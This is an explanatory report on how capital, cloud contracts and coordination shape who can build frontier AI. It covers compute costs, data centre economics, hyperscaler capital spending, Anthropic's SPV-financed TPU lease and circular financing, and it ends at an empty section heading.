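# Capital, cloud access and institutional coordination as conditions for building frontier AI

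## What it takes to train and run a frontier AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. It can write software, answer scientific questions, produce images and operate a computer, whereas earlier AI programs usually did one job each. In late 2026, frontier models include OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's Claude Fable models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the computing power used for frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a developer whose computing power stays flat soon falls behind.

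Few companies build frontier AI models. A developer needs research talent, but also specialised chips, buildings to hold them, electricity, permits and a great deal of money. Chip makers, property developers, utilities, lenders and local authorities control most of these, and the developer has to coordinate them because if the chips or the power supply are missing, the rest sits idle. How far capital, cloud contracts and this coordination decide who can build frontier AI depends on what the work consumes. That is mostly compute, the industry's word for the computing power used to train, study and run AI models.

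### From experiments to a trained model

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of an AI system into stages that overlap in practice. Staff first collect text, images and code from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. Meanwhile, researchers train many small models to find out which data mixtures, designs and settings are worth trying at full size. Customers never see these small models, but training them occupies accelerators, the chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

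Research compute now also runs AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision and do part of the research themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) presents a snapshot of the company's own operations as a model for what other labs might disclose. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic studied more than 30,000 research and engineering agents working at once on its internal platform, and calculated that safety work took 6% of its AI research and development compute. The 6% figure covers a single week in July, so it is weak evidence for the whole year.

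Once the experiments point to a design, the developer commits to a full-size model. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) whenever a prediction is wrong. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators. For example, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 500 trillion trillion operations to train, on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform roughly a thousand trillion operations a second. At that peak speed, 100,000 of them would take about 58 days, and real clusters run well below peak.

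Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge but few useful habits. In post-training, developers instil those habits by training the model further on chosen examples and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, the model produces many attempts for the program to score, so this training needs much the same computation as answering users' questions. Bengio and colleagues rate post-training as moderately compute-intensive and highly labour-intensive.

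How much compute a newcomer would need, and when, depends partly on how much each kind of training contributes to progress. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal scores for perplexity, a measure of how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen before. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same although almost three years separate them. He concludes that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. However, OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. If thezvi's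 reading holds, one enormous pre-training run is not enough to reach the frontier, and a developer also needs a continuous supply of compute for experiments and post-training.

### Serving users

Training produces a file of weights, the model, which Bengio and colleagues distinguish from the system that people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content filters. The system also needs hardware to run on. During inference, the process of answering a question, a group of accelerators holds the weights in memory and calculates the reply piece by piece. Serving millions of users at once requires many copies of the model on many groups of chips. A deployable frontier system therefore consists of a frontier model and the computing capacity to serve it to users at scale.

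After a model is trained, inference continues to cost money for as long as people use the model, and the cost rises with use. Reasoning models add to this cost because their intermediate steps also take computation.

The same chips can often both train models and serve users. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how Anthropic used Project Rainier, an Amazon installation of a million Trainium 2 chips across three US states. Most of the chips served users, but when demand fell in the evening, Anthropic moved some of them to training runs, which it paused the next day. Chips that are serving customers are unavailable to researchers, so a developer short of compute has to choose between selling its current model and building the next one.

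Anthropic reported spending $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. It published its accounts that October in the prospectus that US law requires before a share sale, and updated them on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Shane Downing's article in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, gives a rough breakdown of the spending.

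| US$ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers, at most | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Paying customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's compute, down from 44% a year earlier. Serving all users, paying and free, took about a third. Training, research and the company's own use of Claude took the rest.

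The 27% share for serving reflects a management decision under shortage as well as what customers wanted. Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute", so it would presumably have served more if it had owned or rented more. The small share therefore doesn't show that serving is cheap or optional. Anthropic does not disclose how it makes that decision, and outsiders cannot tell from its accounts how much of the $5.93 billion went into full-size training runs and how much into experiments or agents. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That is compatible with Anthropic's billions, since their figure covers one system and Anthropic's covers six months of everything the company does apart from serving users.

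Compute spending is also growing fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year.

### The inputs and how to measure them

Accelerators do the calculations, but they work only as part of a larger machine. Each one needs fast memory beside it, because it sits idle while it waits for data. Manufacturers mount accelerators, memory, ordinary processors and networking in servers, and stack the servers in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Engineers pack the chips this tightly to let them exchange results quickly. Epoch AI explains that air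 cannot carry away the heat from such dense racks fast enough, so builders run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips and install large chillers outside.

The building mostly delivers electricity and removes heat, so the industry measures data centres by power. A gigawatt of continuous draw is about what the city of Seattle uses on average. When a company announces a gigawatt, the figure may cover the servers alone or the whole facility, in which case cooling and other equipment use part of it. A gigawatt for the servers alone would run at most 10,000 of the Nvidia racks, or 720,000 GPUs.

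Power shows how big a site is but only roughly how much computing it can do, since newer chips do more work with the same electricity. Analysts therefore measure computing ability in H100-equivalents, dividing the combined peak speed of all the accelerators in a stock by the peak speed of one Nvidia H100. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The unit makes different fleets comparable, but it leaves out memory and networking, which often limit how much of the peak speed a training run can use. Project Rainier runs its million Trainium 2 chips on roughly a gigawatt, and Albergotti cautions against ranking it precisely against clusters of other chips, because each design has different strengths and weaknesses.

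Frontier AI depends on both the staff of AI companies and a separate workforce to build data centres. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, a small workforce for a company with $17 billion of quarterly revenue. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code that month, which may keep the number down. Around 3,000 people were on site in July 2025 during the construction of Stargate Abilene, the Texas campus where OpenAI runs its models.

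Epoch AI estimates the cost of the Abilene campus at $32 billion, but money alone cannot ensure that all the parts of such a project are ready at the same time. A campus of that size takes around two years to build, although xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A developer has to decide how much compute to order long before it knows how good its next model will be or how many people will pay for it.

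### Who builds, who rents and who sells

Google and Meta both develop AI models and own data centres. Google also designs its own accelerators, the TPUs, and rents them to others. A research team in such a company competes with colleagues for compute, but it does not have to obtain it from an outside provider.

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing capacity. Anthropic's capital expenditure, or spending on long-lasting assets, was $482 million in the first half of 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, solo 482 milioni di capex ma 782 miliardi di leasing*. That is about a twentieth of its compute bill. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX among its suppliers. The first three sell models that compete with Claude, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs".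 Anthropic has begun to lease dedicated sites from partners who arrange the land and power, which would make it less dependent on those suppliers.

SpaceX's AI division trains the Grok models in data centres that SpaceX owns, and SpaceX sells spare capacity to a direct competitor. SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for "our own AI models" as well as for its customers, as quoted in WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. A company in this position earns money from capacity that its own models do not yet need, and can presumably take the capacity back when the contracts end.

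Cloud companies rent out computing. The largest owners of clouds and data centres are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, are smaller and specialise in renting out accelerators. A cloud company can have several commercial relationships with the same AI developer. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*, Anthropic described its cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors".

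Governments that build nothing themselves still affect AI development by issuing permits, regulating electricity grids and sometimes buying AI services. A country's power capacity limits how much AI computing it can host. Epoch AI projected that AI data centres in the United States would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US power capacity and 2.5% of China's, but 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's. A country with a small grid can still host a few large sites, and a developer based there can rent compute abroad.

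### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

People who call capital or cloud access a prerequisite for frontier AI can mean different things, and evidence for one meaning often does not support another.

An input is **necessary** if nobody can reach the frontier without it. Compute is the clearest example. Anthropic told investors, in a passage Forlini quotes, that building and deploying frontier models both require "enormous and increasing quantities" of it. The spending supports this claim, even though companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus. This doesn't make any particular way of getting compute necessary, since Google, for example, doesn't need a cloud contract with a rival.

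An input is **sufficient** if having it guarantees the result. Money is not sufficient. Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June 2026 but was still turning away demand because it lacked compute.

An input is **binding** if its shortage is what currently limits output, so that more of anything else would not help. Ready-to-use compute came close to this for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term terms, at a much higher price than under its multi-year contracts. That was about half of the quarter's compute bill. The purchases brought some relief, and Anthropic was hardly short of money, with $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of the quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s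 growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The binding input can also change, since a developer that secures its chips may then discover that the site has no grid connection.

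## What a frontier data centre costs and who pays for it

A gigawatt of new computing capacity costs tens of billions of dollars before it earns any revenue. Published figures for the cost of frontier AI range from tens of millions of dollars for one training run to more than $100 billion for one campus. Most of these figures are compatible, because analysts use "cost" to mean four different things.

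Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lasting assets such as servers, buildings and substations. The buyer pays at once but records the expense over the asset's life as depreciation. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Alphabet's statement that about 65% of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. Because depreciation lags behind payment, a company can report a large profit in a quarter when it spends more cash than it takes in. Operating cost is the recurring expense of running a site, mostly electricity, maintenance, wages and taxes.

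The amortised cost of a training run is the part of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus the electricity. The developer keeps the chips and can use them again, so it counts only a fraction of their price towards the run. A future commitment is a payment a company has promised but not yet made. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year.

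The same building can count as capex for its landlord and rent for its tenant, which is why Anthropic, as a tenant, reports so little capex.

### What a gigawatt costs

In May 2026 Epoch AI published a cost model of a hypothetical data centre whose servers can draw one gigawatt. According to its *The finances of AI*, the site would cost $38 billion in upfront capital expenditure and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Epoch AI assumed that an American hyperscaler owns the site, fills it with one type of Nvidia rack and takes all its electricity from the grid.

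To add the purchase price to yearly operating costs, Epoch AI multiplies it by a capital recovery factor. As in a mortgage calculation, the result is the equal yearly payment that would repay the price, with a return for investors, over the asset's life. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networking, so $1 billion of servers costs $240 million a year. It is 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. With operating costs included, the site costs $8.5 billion a year. By working backwards from the two factors, we can estimate that about $24 billion of the $38 billion pays for servers and networking, and about $14 billion for everything else.

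Electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the yearly total, at Epoch AI's average price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and with the servers drawing 71% of their maximum power. Capital costs slightly more than that every month, so a one-month delay in connecting delivered chips to power costs the owner about as much as a year of electricity.

The site's annual cost depends heavily on how long the servers stay useful. It is about $13 billion if they last three years and about $7 billion if they last seven.

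Epoch AI has also published figures that look inconsistent with $38 billion. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but only about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The two figures differ because facility power includes cooling and other equipment, and a whole facility can typically draw about 1.3 times as much power as its servers. A one-gigawatt facility therefore holds only about 0.77 gigawatts of servers. At $44 billion per gigawatt, that comes to about $34 billion, a little above Epoch AI's round figure.

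The difference between $44 billion and $38 billion comes almost entirely from IT hardware, for which the 2025 estimate allows $30 billion and the 2026 model about $24 billion. Both allow about $14 billion for buildings, power equipment and other costs. A recent purchase suggests that hardware can cost more than either estimate allows for it. In June 2026 investors agreed to finance about one gigawatt of Google's TPUs, roughly a million chips, for $35 billion, excluding buildings, according to The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*.

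| Figure | What the gigawatt measures | Cost, US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI model, May 2026 | Servers | 38 |
| Epoch AI data centre database, November 2025 | Servers | 44 |
| Epoch AI data centre database, November 2025 | Whole facility | About 30 |
| TPU purchase, June 2026 | Servers, with no building in the price | About 35 |

A range of $30 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt is reasonable for quickly checking a company's announcement, as long as the reader knows what the company's gigawatt figure measures. Epoch AI forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater campus, which is much larger than one gigawatt, would cost more than $100 billion when complete.

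### What a training run costs

A 90-day training run that used all of Epoch AI's one-gigawatt site would cost about $2.1 billion, which is 90/365 of the site's annual cost. The run would cost $3.2 billion if the servers lasted three years and $1.7 billion if they lasted seven.

A newcomer with $2.1 billion could not do this run, however. Somebody first has to put up $38 billion, 18 times as much, and gets the rest back only if the site stays busy for years after the run ends. A developer can rent instead, but the owner and its lenders then want a commitment to several years of rent, and a company without a long record of profits has to persuade them that it can pay. The amortised figure helps to judge whether a model earned back what it cost, but the up-front figure is a better guide to who can afford such a run.

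Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction for an earlier generation of models in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train in amortised hardware and energy, but that the hardware used to train it cost $800 million to buy. The purchase cost was 20 times the training cost, close to the ratio of 18 in the one-gigawatt example.

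Their method starts from the purchase price of the chips, servers and networking. Hardware loses value as newer chips offer more computation for the same money, and Cottier and colleagues put this loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. Hardware that is a year old when training starts is therefore worth about 72% of its price. The run then uses up value in proportion to the number of chips and the hours they work:

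*amortised hardware cost ≈ starting value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware loses value (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10). Using $24 billion of new servers for 90 days costs about $1.9 billion by this formula, and electricity adds roughly $0.15 billion. The total is close to the $2.1 billion above, partly by luck, because the 2024 method writes off the hardware faster than Epoch AI's 2026 model does but leaves out the building.

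Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of training had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) across 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at their release. Extending that trend from GPT-4, they projected that a single run would cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year. The $2.1 billion run is calculated for a hypothetical site, so it cannot show which estimate was closer.

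The final training run is also only part of the cost. For four models they studied closely, including GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues estimated that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning raised total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. On that basis, a developer with a $2.1 billion final run would need $2.5 billion to $8.4 billion of compute in total. Staff pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of those four models, and energy made up 2% to 6%.

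These multipliers come from models released by 2023, and research agents may have raised them since. Company accounts are the best recent check. Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, which fits the upper part of the range, although that figure covers several models and a good deal besides model development.

### What the largest cloud companies spend

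Hyperscalers pay for most of the data centres that frontier developers use, and their capex has grown so fast that forecasts have repeatedly been too low. The 2025 total depends on which companies are counted. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) covers all five hyperscalers, and its growth rate implies about $440 billion for 2025. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* leaves out Oracle and forecasts 2026 spending of $610 billion to $665 billion. It puts the increase over 2025 at about 70%, which implies $360 billion to $390 billion for that year.

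Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026). That month FactSet (2026) put the five companies above $690 billion for their 2026 financial years, which do not all match the calendar year. In late October the four largest spenders' own guidance totalled $720 billion to $740 billion, by Fitzgerald's count. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* reports that the credit rating agency Moody's, which adds Oracle and the neocloud CoreWeave, puts the total at more than $800 billion.

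For 2027, Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion in capital spending from the four companies, and Moody's expects more than $1 trillion from its six. Bank of America forecasts as much as $1.16 trillion for the hyperscalers, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. JPMorgan expects $1.4 trillion in AI-related capital spending by all companies, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026).

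| Estimate | Companies counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubach | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | 360–390 (implied) | 610–665 | |
| IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog | The same four and Oracle | About 440 (implied) | Over 600 | |
| FactSet | The same four and Oracle | | Over 690 | |
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | | 720–740 | About 1,000 |
| Moody's | The five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | | Over 800 | Over 1,000 |
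| Bank of America | Hyperscalers | | | Up to 1,163 |
| JPMorgan | All companies, AI-related only | | | 1,400 |

*Figures in US$ billion.*

Totals also differ because some analysts include finance leases, under which a company takes on an asset now and pays for it over years. Fitzgerald includes them and puts Amazon's third-quarter capex at $78.7 billion. The Financial Times figure in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* is $75.8 billion. Epoch AI leaves finance leases out when it compares capex with cash flow, because a company pays little cash when it signs one.

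How much the hyperscalers must borrow depends on how their capital expenditure (capex) compares with their operating cash flow, the cash that their businesses generate before investment. Epoch AI fitted trends to quarterly accounts from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash capex at the five hyperscalers grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

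Finance.ua reports that capital expenditure at Alphabet, Meta and Amazon exceeded their operating cash flow by $45.2 billion in the third quarter, whereas a year earlier the three had $36.4 billion left over. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left, so the four companies together were about $27 billion short. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish article, reports that the four companies' capital expenditure over the first nine months was $496.7 billion, almost equal to their operating cash flow of $498 billion. In the same months of 2025 they had $144.3 billion left after capital expenditure. Alphabet and Meta have also stopped buying back their own shares, on which they spent more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

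All five hyperscalers remained profitable, and Moody's thinks that most can carry more debt, but outside investors now pay for part of the expansion. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports that the five had raised $255 billion in shares and bonds by June, more than twice the amount for all of 2025. The Bank of England expects their AI-related bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, about 8% of all bonds sold by companies with investment-grade credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

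### Obligations outside the capex figures

Hyperscalers have also committed to large payments that appear in neither their capex nor their debt. Moody's puts the five companies' debt at about $770 billion in mid-2026 and their other commitments at $2.8 trillion, including about $1 trillion of rent for data centres whose leases have not yet begun.

Much of this construction is financed through a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created for one transaction, which holds the asset, the lease and the debt. In the usual arrangement, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, several sponsors put in equity, the SPV borrows from private lenders, and the hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and often adds a guarantee.

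Meta owns 20% of the Hyperion campus in Louisiana and will rent the buildings from 2029. Its first lease commitment is about $12.3 billion over four years, with options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Lenders would be unlikely to finance such a specialised building on four years' rent alone, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee. If it leaves within 16 years and the campus is then worth less than an agreed threshold, Meta pays the difference. The threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If Meta left when the threshold was $20 billion and the campus was worth $14 billion, it would owe $6 billion.

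Moody's, in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026), explains how both obligations can stay out of the accounts. US rules require a tenant to count the rent for a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, and to record a payout on the guarantee only if one is "probable". Meta can honestly regard renewal as likely but not reasonably certain, and a payout as unlikely, and so record neither. Moody's expects Meta to have to pay one or the other, and may add to its own measure of Meta's debt.

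S&P, a rival rating agency, disagrees. According to IFR, a financial news service, S&P values Meta's guarantee at zero because it expects the campus to be worth enough that Meta would owe nothing even if it left. The vehicle had hired S&P to analyse the structure, which is normal in the bond market but gives some reason for caution. The agencies differ on what a used AI data centre will be worth in the 2030s, which neither can know.

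### How Anthropic leased $35 billion of chips

Meta's profits allow it to borrow, and it uses SPVs partly by choice. The Decoder, citing Financial Times sources, reports that Anthropic had no credit rating and that banks would not lend it enough to buy the TPUs it wanted. Google, which was already spending record sums, did not want the chips on its balance sheet, and neither did Broadcom, which supplies TPUs together with Google. In June 2026 they solved the problem with an SPV called AI XPV Platform.

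The structure depends on Anthropic's commitment to rent the TPU systems for five years, which gave lenders a predictable stream of payments to lend against. Atlas SP Partners, part of the investment firm Apollo, put in $800 million of equity and became the vehicle's owner, according to 董, in *标杆“芯片融资”交易*. Investors led by Apollo's funds, with the investment firm Blackstone and several banks, committed $34.5 billion of debt. The vehicle uses this money to buy about $35 billion of hardware and leases it to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and gradually repays the loans.

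The owner's $800 million covers only about 2% of the total, so lenders needed other protection. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes what they received.

The lenders are partly protected because they release the money as the racks arrive, in about 16 instalments averaging roughly $2.2 billion each over a little more than a year. If Anthropic stopped paying halfway through, the lenders would have lent only about as much as the racks delivered by then had cost. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027.

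The vehicle also divides its debt into three tranches, groups of lenders with different claims on its money:

| Tranche | Size | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

Banks bought the A1 tranche. The buyers of A2 included Athene, Apollo's insurance company. Like other life insurers, Athene needs safe long-term income to meet its obligations to policyholders.

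Broadcom's support is a backstop, a promise to cover part of the lenders' losses if the main payer defaults. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds would go to the A1 and A2 lenders first, and Broadcom would make up their shortfall. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* notes that Broadcom's June quarterly report gives a $29 billion limit on the company's liability.

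If Anthropic defaulted with all the debt outstanding and the racks sold for $12 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would receive the $12 billion, Broadcom would pay them the remaining $18 billion, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion instead, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get back $2 billion of their $4.5 billion. The lower price is more plausible, since a slump in demand for AI is the most likely reason for Anthropic to default and would also reduce the value of used AI chips.

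The interest rates allow a rough estimate of the backstop's value. B lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than A2 lenders. On the $24 billion A2 tranche, that gap is $0.66 billion a year once the tranche is fully drawn, and less as Anthropic's payments reduce the debt. Epoch AI treats the gap as an upper bound on the value of the backstop, because A2 lenders are also repaid first and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone.

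The bound holds for the price of the loan but perhaps not for its size. Investors lent $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise, and nobody knows whether they would have lent nearly eight times as much without it, at 8.5% or any other rate. A saving of $0.66 billion a year is small compared with Anthropic's compute bill of almost $10 billion a quarter. The backstop's larger benefit may have been to make a loan of this size possible, since it allowed insurers and banks to treat most of the debt as a claim on Broadcom.

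Others soon copied the deal. Forkast's *Anthropic SPVs stack $71 billion in chip lease debt in 60 days* reports that Anthropic's vehicles raised twice the original amount within about two months. CNA's *Apollo, Blackstone back Anthropic's $35 billion capacity expansion in new Broadcom tie-up* describes plans for more than 20 gigawatts for Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028. At the price of the first deal, the hardware alone for 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion. In November 2026, SpaceX raised $32 billion of debt to pay for access to chips.

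The vehicle owes the lenders, and Anthropic owes the vehicle five years of rent. Forkast's description of this borrowing as entirely off Anthropic's balance sheet is therefore true of the loans but could mislead. Moody's counts leases as debt once they begin, at least for the hyperscalers, and investors have good reason to do the same for Anthropic.

### Circular financing

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer, lends to it or guarantees its debts, and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products. According to newmoney's *AI*, the Bank of England worries that when a technology company funds a developer that then buys computing power from it, outsiders find it hard to tell how much real demand there is, or who would bear the loss if the developer failed.

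Anthropic's financing has several loops of this kind. Capacity's *How Google's $150bn Anthropic chip deal reshapes AI finance* reports that Alphabet supplies Anthropic with TPUs and owns roughly 14% of the company. Alphabet has also guaranteed part of the rent on data centres that Anthropic will use. Amazon rents computing capacity to Anthropic and owns a stake in it. A rise in the value of that stake accounted for most of the $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income that Amazon reported in the second quarter of 2026, when its net income was $62.6 billion.

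If Anthropic's prospects worsened, Amazon would face both a lower investment gain and a weaker customer. Moody's has warned of this risk across the industry, where technology companies, chipmakers and developers that invest in, lend to and buy from one another could all weaken together, according to Reuters' *AI financing driving private credit growth as refinancing risks rise, Moody's says*. S&P includes some guarantees in its measure of the hyperscalers' debt, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. Nvidia also guarantees other companies' obligations, and some investors have begun to speak of the "Bank of Nvidia". OpenAI has reportedly discussed a $250 billion Nvidia backstop for a campus in Ohio.

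A chipmaker knows better than a bank what its chips can do and who else might want them, so it can sensibly take a risk that a bank would refuse. Supplier finance is therefore not a sign of fraud or weakness. Its soundness depends on whether money from outside the group of companies financing one another eventually pays the bills. Much of Anthropic's money comes from outside that group. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, well above its compute costs, although some of that revenue arrives through the cloud companies that invest in it.

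The industry as a whole is further from covering its costs. Dubach estimates that direct AI revenue covers about 15% of AI-specific capital spending, and cites a calculation by David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia that the industry needs $600 billion a year in revenue to justify its spending. Dubach puts actual revenue at $50 billion to $100 billion. The lower end is out of date, since Anthropic and OpenAI alone passed $70 billion of annualised revenue in the first half of 2026, but even $100 billion would be only a sixth of Cahn's figure.

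A gap between revenue and capex in a single year is also normal for assets that last several years. How long the chips keep bringing in revenue matters more. Dubach argues that rapid falls in the cost of running AI models could make existing chips obsolete before their owners have written them off. In Epoch AI's model, cutting the servers' lifespan to three years raises the yearly cost of a site by about half.

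### Is money the binding constraint?

Epoch AI concludes from Anthropic's deals that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Less than a year later, investors had committed nearly $50 billion in debt, including about $15 billion for data centres. They also bought the $4.5 billion B tranche without any guarantee from Broadcom.

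Anthropic is an unusually favourable case, though, and the timing somewhat weakens the evidence. Epoch AI writes that investors assembled much of the financing before Anthropic's revenue took off. But the TPU deal, which accounts for more than two thirds of the money, closed in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion, and the company had just raised $65 billion from shareholders. Lenders in June were therefore backing a company that had recently grown fivefold rather than a plan. The data centre loans are better evidence of willingness to lend early, but Google backed those loans.

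Reliance on backstops could also limit how much developers can finance. Broadcom promised up to $29 billion for the first gigawatt or so. If it guaranteed 20 gigawatts on the same terms, its promises would reach about $580 billion. It would have to pay only if its customers defaulted, but lenders and rating agencies would start to question whether it could. A developer that no large supplier wants to guarantee would reach this limit much sooner.

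Moody's supports Epoch AI's near-term view more than its warnings suggest. It does not expect demand for AI computing to weaken in 2027, and it expects shortages of chips and power to make American data centres slower and more expensive to build. Key4biz adds that suppliers have already sold almost all the AI memory they can make in 2027 and 2028. Microsoft also faced supply delays. In October 2026, it cut its planned capex for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity.

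Moody's analysts Charleyne Biondi and Vincent Gusdorf warned that if cash generation keeps trailing investment, higher financing costs "could eventually slow spending", especially at companies with less financial room. A loss of confidence in AI would hurt smaller cloud companies and AI developers most, because they depend on outside money. In an early sign of strain, CoreWeave's debt has come under pressure. Many of the private loans that Moody's tracks fall due between 2027 and 2029, when weaker borrowers may have to refinance at higher rates.

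The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes stress in one area more likely to spread to others. It also notes that government bond yields in several advanced economies are near their highest in almost two decades, which raises borrowing costs across the economy. According to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026), the Bank found that some private credit funds had become more selective about AI projects, and warned that stress at one firm could affect the financing terms available to similar firms.

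Lenders can therefore become more cautious long before any large developer defaults, and this would affect some developers more than others. In 2026, Anthropic and the hyperscalers could raise money faster than suppliers could deliver capacity, so supply limited them more than money did. Money was already a constraint for a developer with slower growth and no supplier willing to guarantee its rent, and such a developer would be the first to lose access to funding if lenders' confidence fell.

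## Renting computing power through cloud contracts

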